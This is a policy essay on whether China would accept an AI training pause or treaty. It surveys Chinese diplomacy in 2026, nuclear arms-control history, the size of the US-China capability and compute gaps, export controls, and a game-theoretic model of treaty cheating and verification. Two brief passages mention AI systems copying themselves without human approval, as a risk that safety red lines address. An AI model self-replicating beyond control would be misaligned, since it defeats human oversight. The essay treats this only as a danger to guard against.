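MIRI's draft treaty and Plan A both need China's consent. Plan A predicts that Beijing will agree because it fears disaster and is losing the race. Chinese officials spoke of AI's dangers throughout 2026 and asked for talks about them, but they did not ask for a halt or a cap on training. When prominent Americans called for a slowdown in September, the Foreign Ministry dismissed the idea within two days.

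### What Beijing asks for

Xi and his diplomats kept to a few themes at the three summits. After the May meeting, Foreign Ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun said the two leading AI powers should work together to develop and govern the technology (Gong 2026, *U.S., China agree to launch government-to-government dialogue on AI*). In September, Xi told Trump that each country should make the most of its own strengths instead of guarding against the other, according to Xinhua's Chinese account of the talks. He also said competition should be "a race of catching up with one another", not a wrestling match that somebody loses (Hindustan Times, *Xi Jinping says US, China have 'responsibility to ensure AI development'*).

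In Shenzhen, according to Xinhua's Chinese-language readout, Xi raised AI after drugs, the return of illegal migrants and telephone fraud. He described the whole relationship as resting on "respect, fairness and reciprocity". The Chinese word for reciprocity, *duideng*, also means being on an equal footing.

Chinese officials pair these requests for safety with calls for development. Lianhe Zaobao, a Singaporean newspaper, reported that on 26 October Guo said every country should acquire the basic capability to develop AI independently and asked others to respect each country's "digital sovereignty". On 13 November Foreign Minister Wang Yi told American visitors in Beijing that the two countries should cooperate more on AI and stop treating so much technology as a security matter, according to VOV's *Trung Quốc lại kêu gọi Mỹ tăng cường hợp tác AI* (2026). American export controls conflict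 with Guo's call for every country to have this capability, and a low compute cap like the one MIRI proposes would too.

The fullest official programme is the Global AI Governance Action Plan, which Premier Li Qiang presented in Shanghai in July 2025, three days after Trump published his own AI plan. It calls for shared infrastructure, open-source models, common standards and help for poorer countries. It also calls for a risk-testing system, information sharing about threats, and emergency response. Beijing had therefore endorsed something like an incident channel a year before Bessent proposed one. The plan does not propose limits on what anyone may build.

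Li also proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization at the same conference. Xinhua reported that representatives of 29 countries signed its founding agreement on 16 July 2026, with the UN secretary-general attending, and that it would have its headquarters in Shanghai. The founders include Russia, Belarus, Serbia, Cuba, Brazil and Venezuela, along with ten African and twelve Asian countries, according to the news site Arab48. The United States is not one of them. By October China was inviting more countries to join. The organisation is supposed to promote cooperation and keep AI beneficial, safe and fair, aims that almost any government could accept.

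Beijing says the United Nations should be the main place for making AI rules. In a June 2026 white paper, the State Council called for a UN framework, an effort to prevent an AI arms race and meaningful human control over weapons, according to Mahmud's *China proposes global AI body, urges stronger governance of space, emerging technologies* (2026). At the paper's launch, Zhou Haibing, a senior planning official, said China would explore cooperation on AI regulation but rejected "technological monopoly" (Science and Technology Daily's Chinese report). A second white paper, on 31 October, set out the principle that AI should be people-centred and "for the positive and good" (quoted in Science and Technology Daily's *White Paper on China's International Cooperation in AI Application and Governance Released*, 2026).

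The dialogue with Washington is much narrower than this programme. On 28 September, a foreign journalist asked Guo whether China had accepted the American approach, which concentrates on safety and warnings between particular parties. Guo repeated that the UN should be the main channel and said China was also willing to talk with the United States, according to Lianhe Zaobao's *AI合作机制偏美方思路？*. Wang went further on 23 October and proposed that the two countries discuss "globally-applicable rules and standards" (Xinhua's *China's top diplomat calls for China-US joint efforts on AI development, governance* (2026)). This would give Beijing a say in rules that Bessent had spoken of writing in America and extending to the rest of the world.

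Xinhua's accounts of the September and November meetings do not mention chips, but Chinese ministries raise them elsewhere. When the US Commerce Department restricted remote access to advanced chips on 16 November, China's foreign and commerce ministries both objected (Global Times, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations*, 2026). The commerce ministry threatened countermeasures. Asked the same day about an AI declaration the United States had signed with nine other countries, the Foreign Ministry's Mao Ning said nobody should draw ideological lines in AI or form closed circles (Jiemian's report of the briefing).

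Bessent's aim of keeping powerful models from terrorists and criminals also conflicts with Beijing's promotion of open models, which anyone can download. Global Times' *China advances global AI governance on all fronts* (2026) celebrates Kimi K3, a Chinese model with 2.8 trillion parameters, as the largest open-source model in the world. Neither government can take back such a model once a developer has released it. A serious agreement on non-state actors would therefore require Beijing to restrict releases that it now treats as a national achievement and a gift to poorer countries.

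### The reply to calls for a slowdown

On 14 September a reporter asked Guo about the appeals by Amodei, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk for companies to slow down. He answered that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt global governance, according to the English version in the Los Angeles Times' *Beijing hits back at calls to curb China’s AI development* (2026). In Xinhua's Chinese report, he objected to various "threat narratives". A day later the ministry added that a few countries or companies could not produce a workable solution alone, and that governance needed broad international agreement, according to Lianhe Zaobao's *中国回应AI“放缓论”倡多边主义 学者指中美AI合作需剥离战略竞争*.

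In these answers the ministry objected to the description of China as a threat and to Americans setting the terms. It did not deny that advanced AI could be dangerous or say what China would do if American companies slowed down. Amodei had made his proposal easier to reject by asking in the same essay for tighter chip controls, which he expected to widen the American lead considerably within three to five years. Beijing's reply is therefore weak evidence about how it would treat a slowdown that applied equally to both countries and came without new chip controls.

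Before the September summit, Trump claimed that China also wanted to leave AI as it was. He was partly right, since Beijing had not asked for a slowdown. But Xi publicly called for human control of AI at the summit, and an American official told the Los Angeles Times that this reflected growing concern within China about whether either government could contain the technology (*Xi, in lavish Trump summit, urges 'human control' over AI*, 2026).

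In November Trump told NBC that he and Xi agreed that at least minimal limits would be good, but when asked what "minimal" meant, he said they had not discussed definitions, as 張 (2026) reported in *APEC｜特朗普：有與習主席討論AI 雙方一致認為設部份限制是好事*. Xinhua reported no agreement on limits. In September the Foreign Ministry had also avoided adopting the term "super intelligence", saying that it respected the American wording and inviting further discussion.

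### Arms control as a struggle

Chinese officials at first viewed arms control with suspicion, not as the cooperation that Schelling and Halperin described. In the 1970s they dismissed American and Soviet arms talks as "sham disarmament and real arms expansion". They meant that the superpowers were regulating their own competition while trying to keep everyone else down.

McGuire finds the same suspicion among leading strategists of the People's Liberation Army (PLA) today. He says they describe arms control as a "struggle" in which great powers protect their advantages. They presumably reason that a country that is ahead proposes limits after it has finished the tests or built the weapons it needs, and that the limits then stop the weaker country from doing the same. In this view, inspections are also more dangerous for the weaker country, because it may depend on secrecy to protect a small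 force from attack. A negotiator who sees arms control this way will try to delay until his country has caught up, or demand large concessions for agreeing sooner.

McGuire does not name the strategists. "Struggle" can also sound more hostile in English than it does in Party usage, where the Chinese word, *douzheng*, covers campaigns against corruption and hard bargaining as well as fighting. A strategist who calls arms control a struggle may still want an agreement if it benefits his side, as American negotiators often have.

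In *Understanding Chinese Nuclear Thinking* (2016), Li Bin, a physicist and arms control scholar at Tsinghua University, starts from a lesson that Chinese schoolchildren learn about the nineteenth century, that a backward country gets beaten. He argues that Chinese nuclear planners have worried more about missing a technology than about having fewer weapons. China developed a neutron bomb in the 1980s, for example, but never deployed it.

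Li was writing about nuclear weapons, but if his account holds for AI, Chinese leaders could accept many rules on how AI is used and still refuse even a modest cap on training. The Lima statement restricts what a government may do with AI but leaves its engineers free to learn. A cap on training would stop them from learning how to build the next model, which would raise the fear that Li describes.

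Chinese writers usually cite the Soviet Union as a warning, but they draw two different lessons from it. The strategists McGuire describes say that Soviet concessions in arms talks weakened Moscow and contributed to its decline, a view that will make those who hold it distrust limits. Other Chinese analysts blame the arms race for exhausting the Soviet economy. They cite this as a reason for China not to match American weapons one for one, and they may welcome limits as a way out of an expensive competition. The Chinese counterpart who told Beall that the Cold War "did not end well" for the Soviets could have meant either lesson.

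McGuire adds that Chinese leaders never went through anything like the Cuban Missile Crisis, so they lack the sense of responsibility it gave Americans and Russians. But he overlooks 1969, when Moscow hinted at a nuclear attack on China after deadly fighting on the Sino-Soviet border. That October, Chinese leaders left Beijing because they feared an attack. The two governments opened border talks but did not agree to limit any weapons. If anything, this suggests that a frightening AI accident might not produce an agreement.

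China's conduct has also not always fit the theory. In 1996 it signed the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty after only 45 tests, compared with more than a thousand by the United States. It completed a final series of tests before signing, which fits the theory, but it still accepted a limit that left it far behind in testing experience. Neither country has ratified the treaty.

### Why China refuses nuclear limits

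China has never accepted a limit on the number of its nuclear weapons. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute estimated that in early 2025 China had about 600 warheads, while the United States had about 3,700 in its military stockpile and Russia about 4,300. Chinese diplomats invoke the principle that the countries with the largest arsenals bear a "special and primary responsibility" for disarmament. They argue that Washington and Moscow should make deep cuts first, and that other nuclear states can join later. When Trump suggested talks with Russia and China in August 2025, Chinese foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun called China's participation "neither reasonable nor realistic".

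Fu Cong, then head of the Foreign Ministry's arms control department, put the point more sharply in July 2020. He said that if the United States was ready to come down to China's level, China would be happy to join the talks the next day. He knew Washington would not do this. But the remark fits the principle, because China objects to a treaty that would make its inferiority permanent and so has less reason to object to one that would end it.

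American critics reply that China uses the principle as an excuse to build more warheads. The Pentagon expects the Chinese arsenal to pass 1,000 warheads by 2030. That would still be far fewer than the American or Russian total, but it would no longer look like the small deterrent China says it wants. The critics think Beijing will discuss limits only when it no longer needs to catch up. Either reading implies that China will refuse equal percentage cuts or a freeze for the next several years.

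China does join statements about nuclear danger that don't limit warhead numbers. After their first three-way meeting on 19 November 2026, Xi, Trump and Vladimir Putin reaffirmed that nobody can win a nuclear war and promised to discuss reducing nuclear risks, according to *APEC Summit* (2026), by the Russian state outlet Sputnik. Beijing's AI diplomacy looks similar so far. China has accepted a dialogue, an alert channel and the principle of human control, but no restriction on what its companies may train.

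If Beijing applied its nuclear principle to AI, it would ask the Americans to slow down first. By McGuire's 2 percent estimate, the imbalance in new AI computing power is even larger than the one in warheads. Chinese diplomats would have a strong claim to be the smaller power if a treaty compared the two countries by compute, but not if it compared them by capability, since the best Chinese models are only months behind.

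### Chinese opinion beyond the ministries

Some of China's most prominent computer scientists regard losing control of AI as a real danger. In March 2024 Andrew Yao, who won the Turing Award, computing's highest prize, and several Chinese colleagues met Western researchers in Beijing and signed a statement of red lines. One was that no AI system should be able to copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and help. In October 2025 Yao also signed an international call to prohibit the development of superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe and the public supports it. The 2025 edition of China's AI Safety Governance Framework, a government-backed technical document, also discusses the loss of human control over AI.

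Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, has warned that uncontrolled misuse of AI could endanger political security, ideological stability and critical infrastructure, according to the Bulgarian news site Vesti. The first two are threats to Party rule, so when Chinese officials call for AI to stay under control, Americans should ask whose control they mean. A laboratory could address those two concerns by training a chatbot to avoid forbidden subjects and still be unable to stop an agent that copied itself to other computers.

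Vesti also reports that the leadership treats regulation at home and competition abroad as separate matters, and so far has not wanted outsiders to limit Chinese development. Vice-premier Ding Xuexiang told the World Economic Forum in January 2025 that developing AI without safeguards was like accelerating on a motorway without being sure of the brakes, but he didn't suggest that another country should be able to impose safeguards on China.

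Sun Chenghao, who studies international security at Tsinghua, takes a middle position. He told Lianhe Zaobao that measures against chip smuggling or distillation could be justified on security and intellectual property grounds. In his view, they become competition policy when they are judged mainly by whether they delay China. He thinks the two countries disagree less about whether safety matters than about who defines the rules. He would start with limited risks that neither country wants and that both can verify. These are close to what Beall proposes to put below his competition floor.

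Writers at the other end of the debate see American calls for restraint mainly as containment. Global Times called Amodei's essay a "Cold War playbook" and later accused him of using national security to protect a commercial monopoly. In the same week, the commerce ministry responded to an FBI warning about Chinese distillation by saying that many AI companies use the technique and that Washington wanted a "monopoly of the AI industry". Neither complaint addresses Amodei's warnings about AI agents, which are serious regardless of his company's commercial interests.

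It is hard to tell how much influence each group has. Chinese scientists can warn about extinction in print without official punishment, which suggests the leadership tolerates the view. But the scientists do not set policy on chips or nuclear weapons. State media can also amplify the containment reading whenever the government wants to.

### Rival accounts of the Geneva talks

McGuire's main evidence that China wants technology more than safety is his account of the May 2024 Geneva talks, where American technical experts met Chinese diplomats who complained about export controls on chips. His post under Biden made him well placed to know, but he is also defending those controls.

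The Chinese Foreign Ministry described the same meeting as professional and constructive. It said its delegates had taken a stern position against American "restrictions and suppression" in AI, which confirms the complaint McGuire reports. It also said both governments had recognised the technology's risks, and that China wanted the UN to be the main channel for governing it. The head of the ministry's North American department led the Chinese delegation, which included members from the science and industry ministries and the internet regulator. The leaders of the American delegation, Tarun Chhabra of the National Security Council and Seth Center of the State Department, were also policy officials.

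These accounts differ mainly over what the complaint meant. To McGuire, China's decision to bring up chips showed that its interest in safety was a pretext. A Chinese diplomat could answer that it would have been strange not to mention chips when Washington was asking China to discuss the dangers of a technology it was trying to keep China from having. Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society raised the issue from Beijing's perspective in September 2026, asking what cooperation on frontier safety would look like if the United States also restricted China's frontier compute. The complaint alone doesn't prove that Beijing was indifferent to safety.

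### Telling a wish for technology from a wish for safety

Beijing could want both chips and fewer accidents, so it is useful to ask which it would give up for the other. Its conduct can help answer this, although some of it fits either motive.

| Conduct | If technology comes first | If safety comes first | Record to early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Response to new chip controls | Suspends the AI talks or demands relief as their price | Protests but keeps talking about safety | Ministries protested on 16 November; Xi still raised AI safety on 19 November |
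| Choice of delegates | Trade officials and diplomats | Regulators and laboratory engineers too | Trade negotiators held the September talks |
| Aim in an exchange on testing | Test problems, methods and access to models | Comparable results and agreed danger levels | No published terms |
| An accident in a Chinese laboratory | Silence, or a request for something in return | A prompt warning | No public case |

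Xi's decision to keep talking after the November chip rules may not be evidence of a safety motive. In The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*, Alicia Garcia Herrero of the bank Natixis says China needs to stop the "spiral of additional export controls" and sees Trump as its best hope. If she is right, a Chinese leader who cared only about chips would also have kept talking. China's choice of trade negotiators is also weak evidence about its motive, because they were meeting Bessent, who handles trade for the American side.

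A third motive for Beijing may be international standing. Talks between "two AI powers" treat China as America's equal, and the Shanghai organisation lets it speak for poorer countries. Both can raise China's standing without requiring any chips or making any model safer.

China's past use of talks gives some reason for doubt. In July 2024 it suspended nuclear arms control discussions with Washington to protest American weapons sales to Taiwan. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, the Chinese defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. If Beijing suspended the AI dialogue over chips but kept answering the incident channel, that would be better evidence that it worries about accidents than anything Xi has said.

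The United States has also misjudged such exchanges, or at least ended them before their value was clear. In the 1990s American and Chinese nuclear laboratories worked together to track nuclear material and protect it from theft. Washington stopped the programme after a congressional committee accused China in 1999 of stealing warhead designs. The accusation did not concern the programme, but American officials could no longer defend inviting Chinese weapons scientists to share methods. An AI testing exchange could end the same way unless it follows Singer's recommendation to exclude the methods most useful for building stronger models. China would gain little technology by joining on those terms, so a wish for safety would be the more likely reason for joining.

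## How large the American lead is, and whether a freeze would keep it

A freeze would require China to stop while it was still behind, so both governments would want to know the size of the gap. Estimates published in 2026 range from almost nothing to nine months. Much of the disagreement arises because people measure different things, and the estimates given in months are closer together than the headlines make them seem.

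### Why estimates of the lead differ

Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, combines many tests into one score for each model. It then compares release dates to see how much earlier an American model first reached the best Chinese model's score. It found that from 2023 to December 2025, when its data end, Chinese models trailed American ones by an average of seven months, and always by between four and 14 months. DeepSeek's V3.2, released in December 2025, scored about the same as OpenAI's o4-mini, released that April.

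A later comparison by Epoch AI found a smaller gap, but it compared open and closed models rather than Chinese and American ones. Since January 2026, the best open models have been an average of four months behind the best closed ones, which stay on their developers' servers. Most of the strongest open models are Chinese, but some Chinese models are closed and some American ones are open. The four-month gap corresponded to eight points on Epoch's scale. OpenAI took about eight months to make a similar gain between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, so the same gap in points can represent different lengths of time.

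The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026. Its method gives each model a score for ability and each question a score for difficulty, and the difference between them determines the chance of a correct answer. Giving equal weight to hacking, software engineering, natural science, abstract reasoning and mathematics, CAISI (2026) placed the model level with GPT-5, about eight months behind the frontier. On the tests DeepSeek chose for its own report, the same model looked only two months behind.

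In CAISI's evaluation, DeepSeek V4 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 both scored 96 percent on problems from a 2024 mathematics contest. But on a software test that CAISI built and kept private, DeepSeek V4 scored 44 percent and GPT-5.5 scored 78 percent. A test can't show which model is better if every good model scores above 90 percent on it. Developers can also train their models for a public test, which they can't do for a private one.

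Reports of near parity mostly rely on gaps in test scores. Caixin Global (2026) reported that Stanford's AI Index put the gap between the best American and Chinese models at 2.7 percent. In October, Bloomberg Intelligence found that DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash had scored 81.1 on LiveBench, a public set of tests, 3 percent below Anthropic's best score of 83.4. The gap had been 15 percent earlier in the year, according to The Business Times' *US lead in AI over China narrows after DeepSeek gains* (2026). Chinese models clearly improved on these tasks, but models that score within a few percent of each other on an easy test can still be many months apart on a harder one.

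Kimi K3, released by the Chinese company Moonshot in July, got the same mixed reception. It beat the best available models from Anthropic and OpenAI in a ranking for coding the visible part of websites, and Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) described the race as reset overnight. A week later, the British and American government testers, UK AISI and CAISI, published hacking results in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). On average, Kimi K3 completed 17 of the 32 steps of a simulated attack on a company network, while the strongest American models reached step 28.5. In a separate test with 41 flaws in the software behind Google's Chrome browser, the leading models took full control in 20 cases on average and Kimi K3 in none.

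Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) had earlier measured how many months open models trail closed ones at hacking. It found that GLM-5.2, a Chinese open model from June 2026, matched a closed model four months older on short tasks and one almost seven months older on the simulated attack. The gap had been six to ten months for models released between January and September 2025. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber* (2026) warns that this narrowing doesn't show whether open models will repeat the large jumps that Anthropic's Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April.

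By late November the gap seemed to be widening again. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* cites an Epoch estimate of six to seven months between GLM 5.3 and Claude Opus 5.5, and forecasts that chip restrictions and better defences against distillation could stretch the gap to nine. The better 2026 measurements of general ability range from four to eight months, so McGuire's eight is at the upper end. All of these measurements compare released models, so they could miss a stronger unreleased model in either country.

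### Each country's share of compute

The American lead in compute is much larger. Epoch AI estimated that in May 2025 the United States had about three-quarters of the computing power of the world's AI chip clusters and China had 15 percent. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71 percent of the world's AI compute by the end of that year, up from 63 percent in early 2024, according to Epoch.

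On Epoch's May 2025 figures, China had about a fifth of America's compute. That is ten times McGuire's 2 percent, which covers only this year's production. Epoch's figure includes imported chips, but not those Chinese companies rent abroad.

China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, and Americans often cite this as a reason to expect China to catch up. Qian answers that cheap power helps China run less efficient chips but can't replace the advanced chips and memory it lacks. She also finds little sign that researchers are leaving for China. Of 100 AI researchers of Chinese origin who worked at American institutions in 2019, 87 still did in 2025.

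### What export controls have slowed, and how they leak

Nobody can observe how good Chinese models would be without export controls, so evidence of their effect is indirect. Robert Lea, the analyst who wrote the Bloomberg Intelligence report, takes the narrowing gap as a reason to doubt that the controls are useful. But Chinese companies obtained a large share of their chips despite the controls. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that smugglers had brought the equivalent of 660,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips into China by the end of 2025, about a third of the country's compute. The true number could be anywhere from 290,000 to 1.6 million.

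Trade records suggest that some servers are smuggled into China through Malaysia. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Epoch considers the difference consistent with smuggling. If its estimates are right, Chinese progress through 2025 is better evidence of how weakly Washington enforced its export controls than of what strict controls would do.

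Chinese companies could also legally rent restricted chips in other countries, because the controls covered shipments, not use over the internet. One supplier was Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company with chips in Malaysian data centres. The Commerce Department has investigated it since 2024 for possible export violations, and Nvidia stopped selling to it in 2025. In November 2026 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned after scrutiny of his ties to a former head of Megaspeed. Trump suggested that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick might have delayed restrictions on the company to avoid a "blow up" with China, according to ETV Bharat's *Trump Administration Moves To Block China From Indirect Access* (2026). If so, Washington was already holding back enforcement to keep good relations with Beijing.

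The Commerce Department's rule of 16 November mainly covers rented computing power. A supplier now needs a licence if it knows that a data centre anywhere in the world will provide more than a set amount of computing power to a company headquartered in China or another restricted country. The limit equals about 750 H100 or H200 chips, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). Linked data centres count as one. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that the rule can also apply to chips already installed abroad if their owner later rents them to Chinese customers.

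Suppliers also need licences to send the most advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. Companies with American headquarters are exempt if they report every month, and data centres that already serve Chinese customers have 90 days to get permission, according to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026). Officials will decide on applications case by case, so the rule isn't a ban, according to Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026). Trump could therefore relax the rule in a bargain with Xi without rewriting it.

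The limit still permits modest training runs. At full speed, 750 H100s could do the calculations that went into DeepSeek-R1 in about two months. They would need more than 20 years for xAI's Grok 4, if Epoch AI is right about how much compute that model took. A Chinese company could rent just under the limit from each of several unconnected data centres, but it would struggle to train one large model that way.

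The 90 days end in February 2027, so no measurement of the lead yet reflects the rule's full effect. Early signs suggest that losing rented chips hurts Chinese developers. Tom's Hardware, citing Reuters, reports that Zhipu, which develops the GLM models, has postponed releases because of the loss. Chinese substitutes are still far weaker. Huawei's upcoming Ascend 950DT chip can perform about one twenty-fifth as many low-precision calculations per second as Nvidia's Rubin. The small number of Chinese orders for the H200 is therefore not evidence that Chinese chips are good enough.

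### What happens if the leader stops alone

A lead of six months doesn't mean that China would catch up six months after American companies stopped. In *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), the economist Li Gan explains why, using a mathematical model of two countries developing AI. The model covers the period from AI that can automate machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field, which takes the leader 18 months at full speed. Many of the starting numbers come from the AI Futures Project, and Gan presents them as an illustration, not as estimates of the United States and China.

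In this model, the follower progresses through its own research and through diffusion, which closes a fixed share of the remaining gap each month (10.6 percent in Gan's example). The follower therefore gains more from copying when the gap is wide. Once the leader stops, the gap shrinks and there is less to copy each month, so the follower relies more and more on its own slower research.

In a simplified version of Gan's model with constant research speed, the follower catches up ln(1 + *u*)/*δ* months after the leader stops. Here *δ* is the share of the gap that diffusion closes each month, and *u* is the follower's progress from diffusion divided by its progress from its own research when the leader stops. In the full model, a follower that was six months behind and drew 81 percent of its initial progress from diffusion would need 12 months to catch up.

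Gan calculated the 81 percent from the AI Futures Project's judgments that the lag is six months and the catch-up time is 12 months, by working out how much diffusion would make both true. In the simplified version, a four-month lag with the same catch-up time would imply 94 percent, and an eight-month lag 58 percent. CAISI and AISI measure how far apart the models are, but that doesn't show how much of China's progress comes from copying.

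The leader could also slow down instead of stopping. It would stay ahead as long as it advanced at least as fast as the follower could through its own research. In Gan's example, this would take under 1 percent of the leader's compute, compared with 50 percent at full speed. But its lead would shrink until it had almost no time to react to a surprise. Slowing down can even be dangerous if the other country keeps racing. When Gan has the leader slow down whenever the monthly risk gets too high, the chance of a global catastrophe rises from 80 to 97 percent, because most of the delay comes late, when AI is most dangerous and the follower can catch up.

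### What happens if both stop

If both countries stop and keep their word, the leader keeps the same lead in capability. Under Gan's assumptions, the safety gain depends on how long they can both pause. A 12-month pause by both countries leaves a 27 percent chance of catastrophe, hardly better than the 29 percent if the leader pauses alone. A 24-month pause by both leaves a 7 percent chance. But Gan assumes here that the danger ends when the first country finishes developing its AI. If the other country's AI remains dangerous until that country finishes too, the chance of catastrophe with a 24-month pause is 79 percent.

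While both countries are paused, they keep adding chips. In Gan's example, compute doubles every six months, and quadrupling it doubles the speed of research, so a country that began cheating late in the pause would move faster than one that cheated at the start. A follower that cheated from the start would need 12 months to catch the frozen leader, compared with 8.61 months if it began after one year and 5.74 if it began after two. This catch-up time is the leader's response window, the time it has to discover the cheating and act. The window shrinks even though the gap between the models stays the same.

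Gan then asks whether two governments would both choose to comply. Each gets 1 point for surviving and up to 4 more for strategic control, which the two countries normally divide equally. The chance of catastrophe is 10 percent if both pause, 20 percent if one advances and 40 percent if both race. Developing AI costs 0.8 points and pausing costs 0.2. This gives four results for each country:

- Both pause: 0.9 × (1 + 2) − 0.2 = 2.5.
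- It breaks out and the other country doesn't respond in time: 0.8 × (1 + 4) − 0.8 = 3.2.
- Both race: 0.6 × (1 + 2) − 0.8 = 1.0.
- It waits while the other country advances: 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 = 0.6.

Cheating is tempting because a country that cheats undetected gets 3.2, compared with 2.5 for complying. But if the other country discovers the cheating in time and starts racing again, the cheater gets only 1.0. A 32 percent chance of discovery is enough to make cheating no better than complying.

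In Gan's model, countries discover cheating at random times, at a rate that depends on how much they spend on monitoring. The rate needed to deter cheating is 0.383 divided by the response window in months. The 0.383 is the natural logarithm of 2.2/1.5, where 2.2 is what a country gains over racing if it cheats successfully and 1.5 is what it gains over racing if it cooperates. With a 12-month window, the required rate is about 0.032 discoveries a month.

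The burden of monitoring also limits how much of it the countries will accept. Gan sets this burden at 27 points per country for each finding per month. Cooperation is worth 1.5 points more than racing, so neither country would accept monitoring that produces more than 1.5/27, or about 0.056, findings per month. At that rate, the response window must be at least 6.89 months. The window shrinks to that length 18.9 months into the pause.

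| Months into the pause | Response window in months | Findings a month needed | Findings a month affordable | Can cooperation last? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.00 | 0.032 | 0.056 | Yes |
| 12 | 8.61 | 0.044 | 0.056 | Yes |
| 18 | 7.10 | 0.054 | 0.056 | Yes |
| 24 | 5.74 | 0.067 | 0.056 | No |

If monitoring cost half as much, cooperation could last until month 31.8, and if it cost twice as much, cooperation couldn't begin. If a country needed two months to restart its own programme after discovering a breakout, cooperation would end eight months sooner. If the treaty also made both countries do equal amounts of safety research, it could last until month 25.5. All of these periods are well short of the five-year pause in Plan A.

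The window shrinks only because compute grows, so a treaty that limited chips as well as training could slow or stop the shrinking. MIRI's draft treaty would let the two governments cap chip production. Export controls that slowed the growth of Chinese compute would also help, but they wouldn't limit American compute.

Gan's standard for deterrence is also lower than most governments would accept. A 32 percent chance of discovery gives a cheater a 68 percent chance of success. Even if both countries spent as much as they were willing to, a breakout at the start would succeed about half the time. Gan assumes that governments care only about average results, but leaders would probably want much better odds before trusting a rival with their country's survival.

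### Whether the ranking would last

In Gan's model, a freeze would preserve America's lead for as long as both countries complied. The lead would also hold up fairly well against cheating. If the follower secretly advanced from the first day of a 36-month pause and the leader did nothing until the pause ended, the follower would overtake the leader for a time, but the leader would still be the first to reach AI that surpasses all human scientists, in month 39.6. The danger for the leader is what the follower might do while ahead.

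These results depend on a follower that can do little research by itself. In Gan's example, the follower's own research equals only what 1.7 percent of the leader's compute would produce. By Epoch's count, China had about 20 percent of America's compute in May 2025. If Chinese laboratories used it as efficiently, they could do about 45 percent as much research as the Americans under Gan's assumptions. In his closest case to that, where the follower does 42 percent as much research, it catches up in 7.6 months and cooperation lasts only until month 2.5. This comparison may overstate the problem, because China's compute is spread over many companies that also need it to serve customers, but the 12-month window could still be much too long.

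Washington could lengthen the catch-up time by slowing China's research or reducing diffusion. Halving the growth of the follower's research capacity extends the catch-up time from 12 to 13.3 months, and cutting its research speed by a quarter extends it to 13.5. Halving diffusion extends it to 14.9. In this example, protecting American models from distillation and theft would delay catch-up longer than the chip restrictions that Gan tests. He doesn't model what any of these measures would cost or how severe a cut McGuire's maximum pressure might achieve.

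### If China expects less from the treaty

Gan assumes that the two countries would have equal control, whether under a treaty or in a race. He also tries unequal shares, but keeps each country's share the same in both situations. If the leader expects a 55 percent share, cooperation lasts only until month 10.8, and at 60 percent only until month 2.9. Americans who want a freeze to secure a lasting advantage are imagining a different case, in which China might do well in a race but would have to accept less under the treaty.

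Gan doesn't calculate that case. The table below shows it, along with a case in which American pressure has lowered China's expectations everywhere. Both are new calculations that use Gan's formulas, his illustrative values and the 12-month window at the start of a pause.

| China's position | Equal shares (Gan) | Half of control in a race, a quarter under the treaty | A quarter either way |
|---|---|---|---|
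| Payoff if both comply | 2.5 | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| Payoff if both race | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.4 |
| Gain from complying | 1.5 | 0.6 | 1.2 |
| Findings a month needed | 0.032 | 0.108 | 0.071 |
| Findings a month it would pay for | 0.056 | 0.022 | 0.044 |
| Does an agreement hold? | Yes | No | No |

If China expected half of the control in a race but only a quarter under the treaty, it would still prefer a treaty that both countries kept, because racing is so dangerous. But the treaty would be worth only 0.6 points more to China than racing, and a successful breakout would still yield 3.2. Deterring a breakout would take about five times as much monitoring as China would be willing to pay for. For an agreement to hold even on the first day, China would have to expect about 43 percent of the control under the treaty, or monitoring would have to cost about a fifth of what Gan assumes.

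An American president could sign a freeze that left the United States ahead, as long as Beijing expected to keep nearly as much influence as it could win by racing. Promising Americans permanent dominance would lead Beijing to expect less, which is a problem for the argument that limits would preserve America's lead. The United States would have no reason to cheat on the unequal treaty, since it would get 3.4 points from keeping it and 3.2 from breaking it. But the terms that best protected the treaty from American cheating would also give China the strongest reason to cheat.

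### If pressure lowers what China expects everywhere

Maximum pressure is meant to make a modest treaty look better to China by lowering what it expects from a race. On these numbers it does. When China's expected share of control in a race falls from half to a quarter, its gain from complying doubles from 0.6 to 1.2. But China would also have less to lose by cheating, because getting caught would only return it to a race worth 0.4 points. Deterring it would still take more monitoring than it would accept.

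China's threat to resume racing would also stop being credible. If China discovered an American breakout, it would get 0.4 points from racing and 0.6 from waiting, so it would wait. The United States would have no reason to break out given these payoffs, but Chinese leaders would have to take that on trust.

McGuire could reply that a longer lead would give Washington more time to respond, and that helps his case considerably. With a quarter of control either way, an agreement could begin if the response window were at least 19 months. In Gan's simplified version, a halted leader stays ahead for at least as long as its original lead, so the 18 to 24 month lead that McGuire hopes for might be enough. But if the same pressure cut China's expected share to a tenth, the window would have to be about 30 months. Maximum pressure works in this model only if it lengthens the response window faster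 than it reduces China's reasons to comply.

### What the model leaves out

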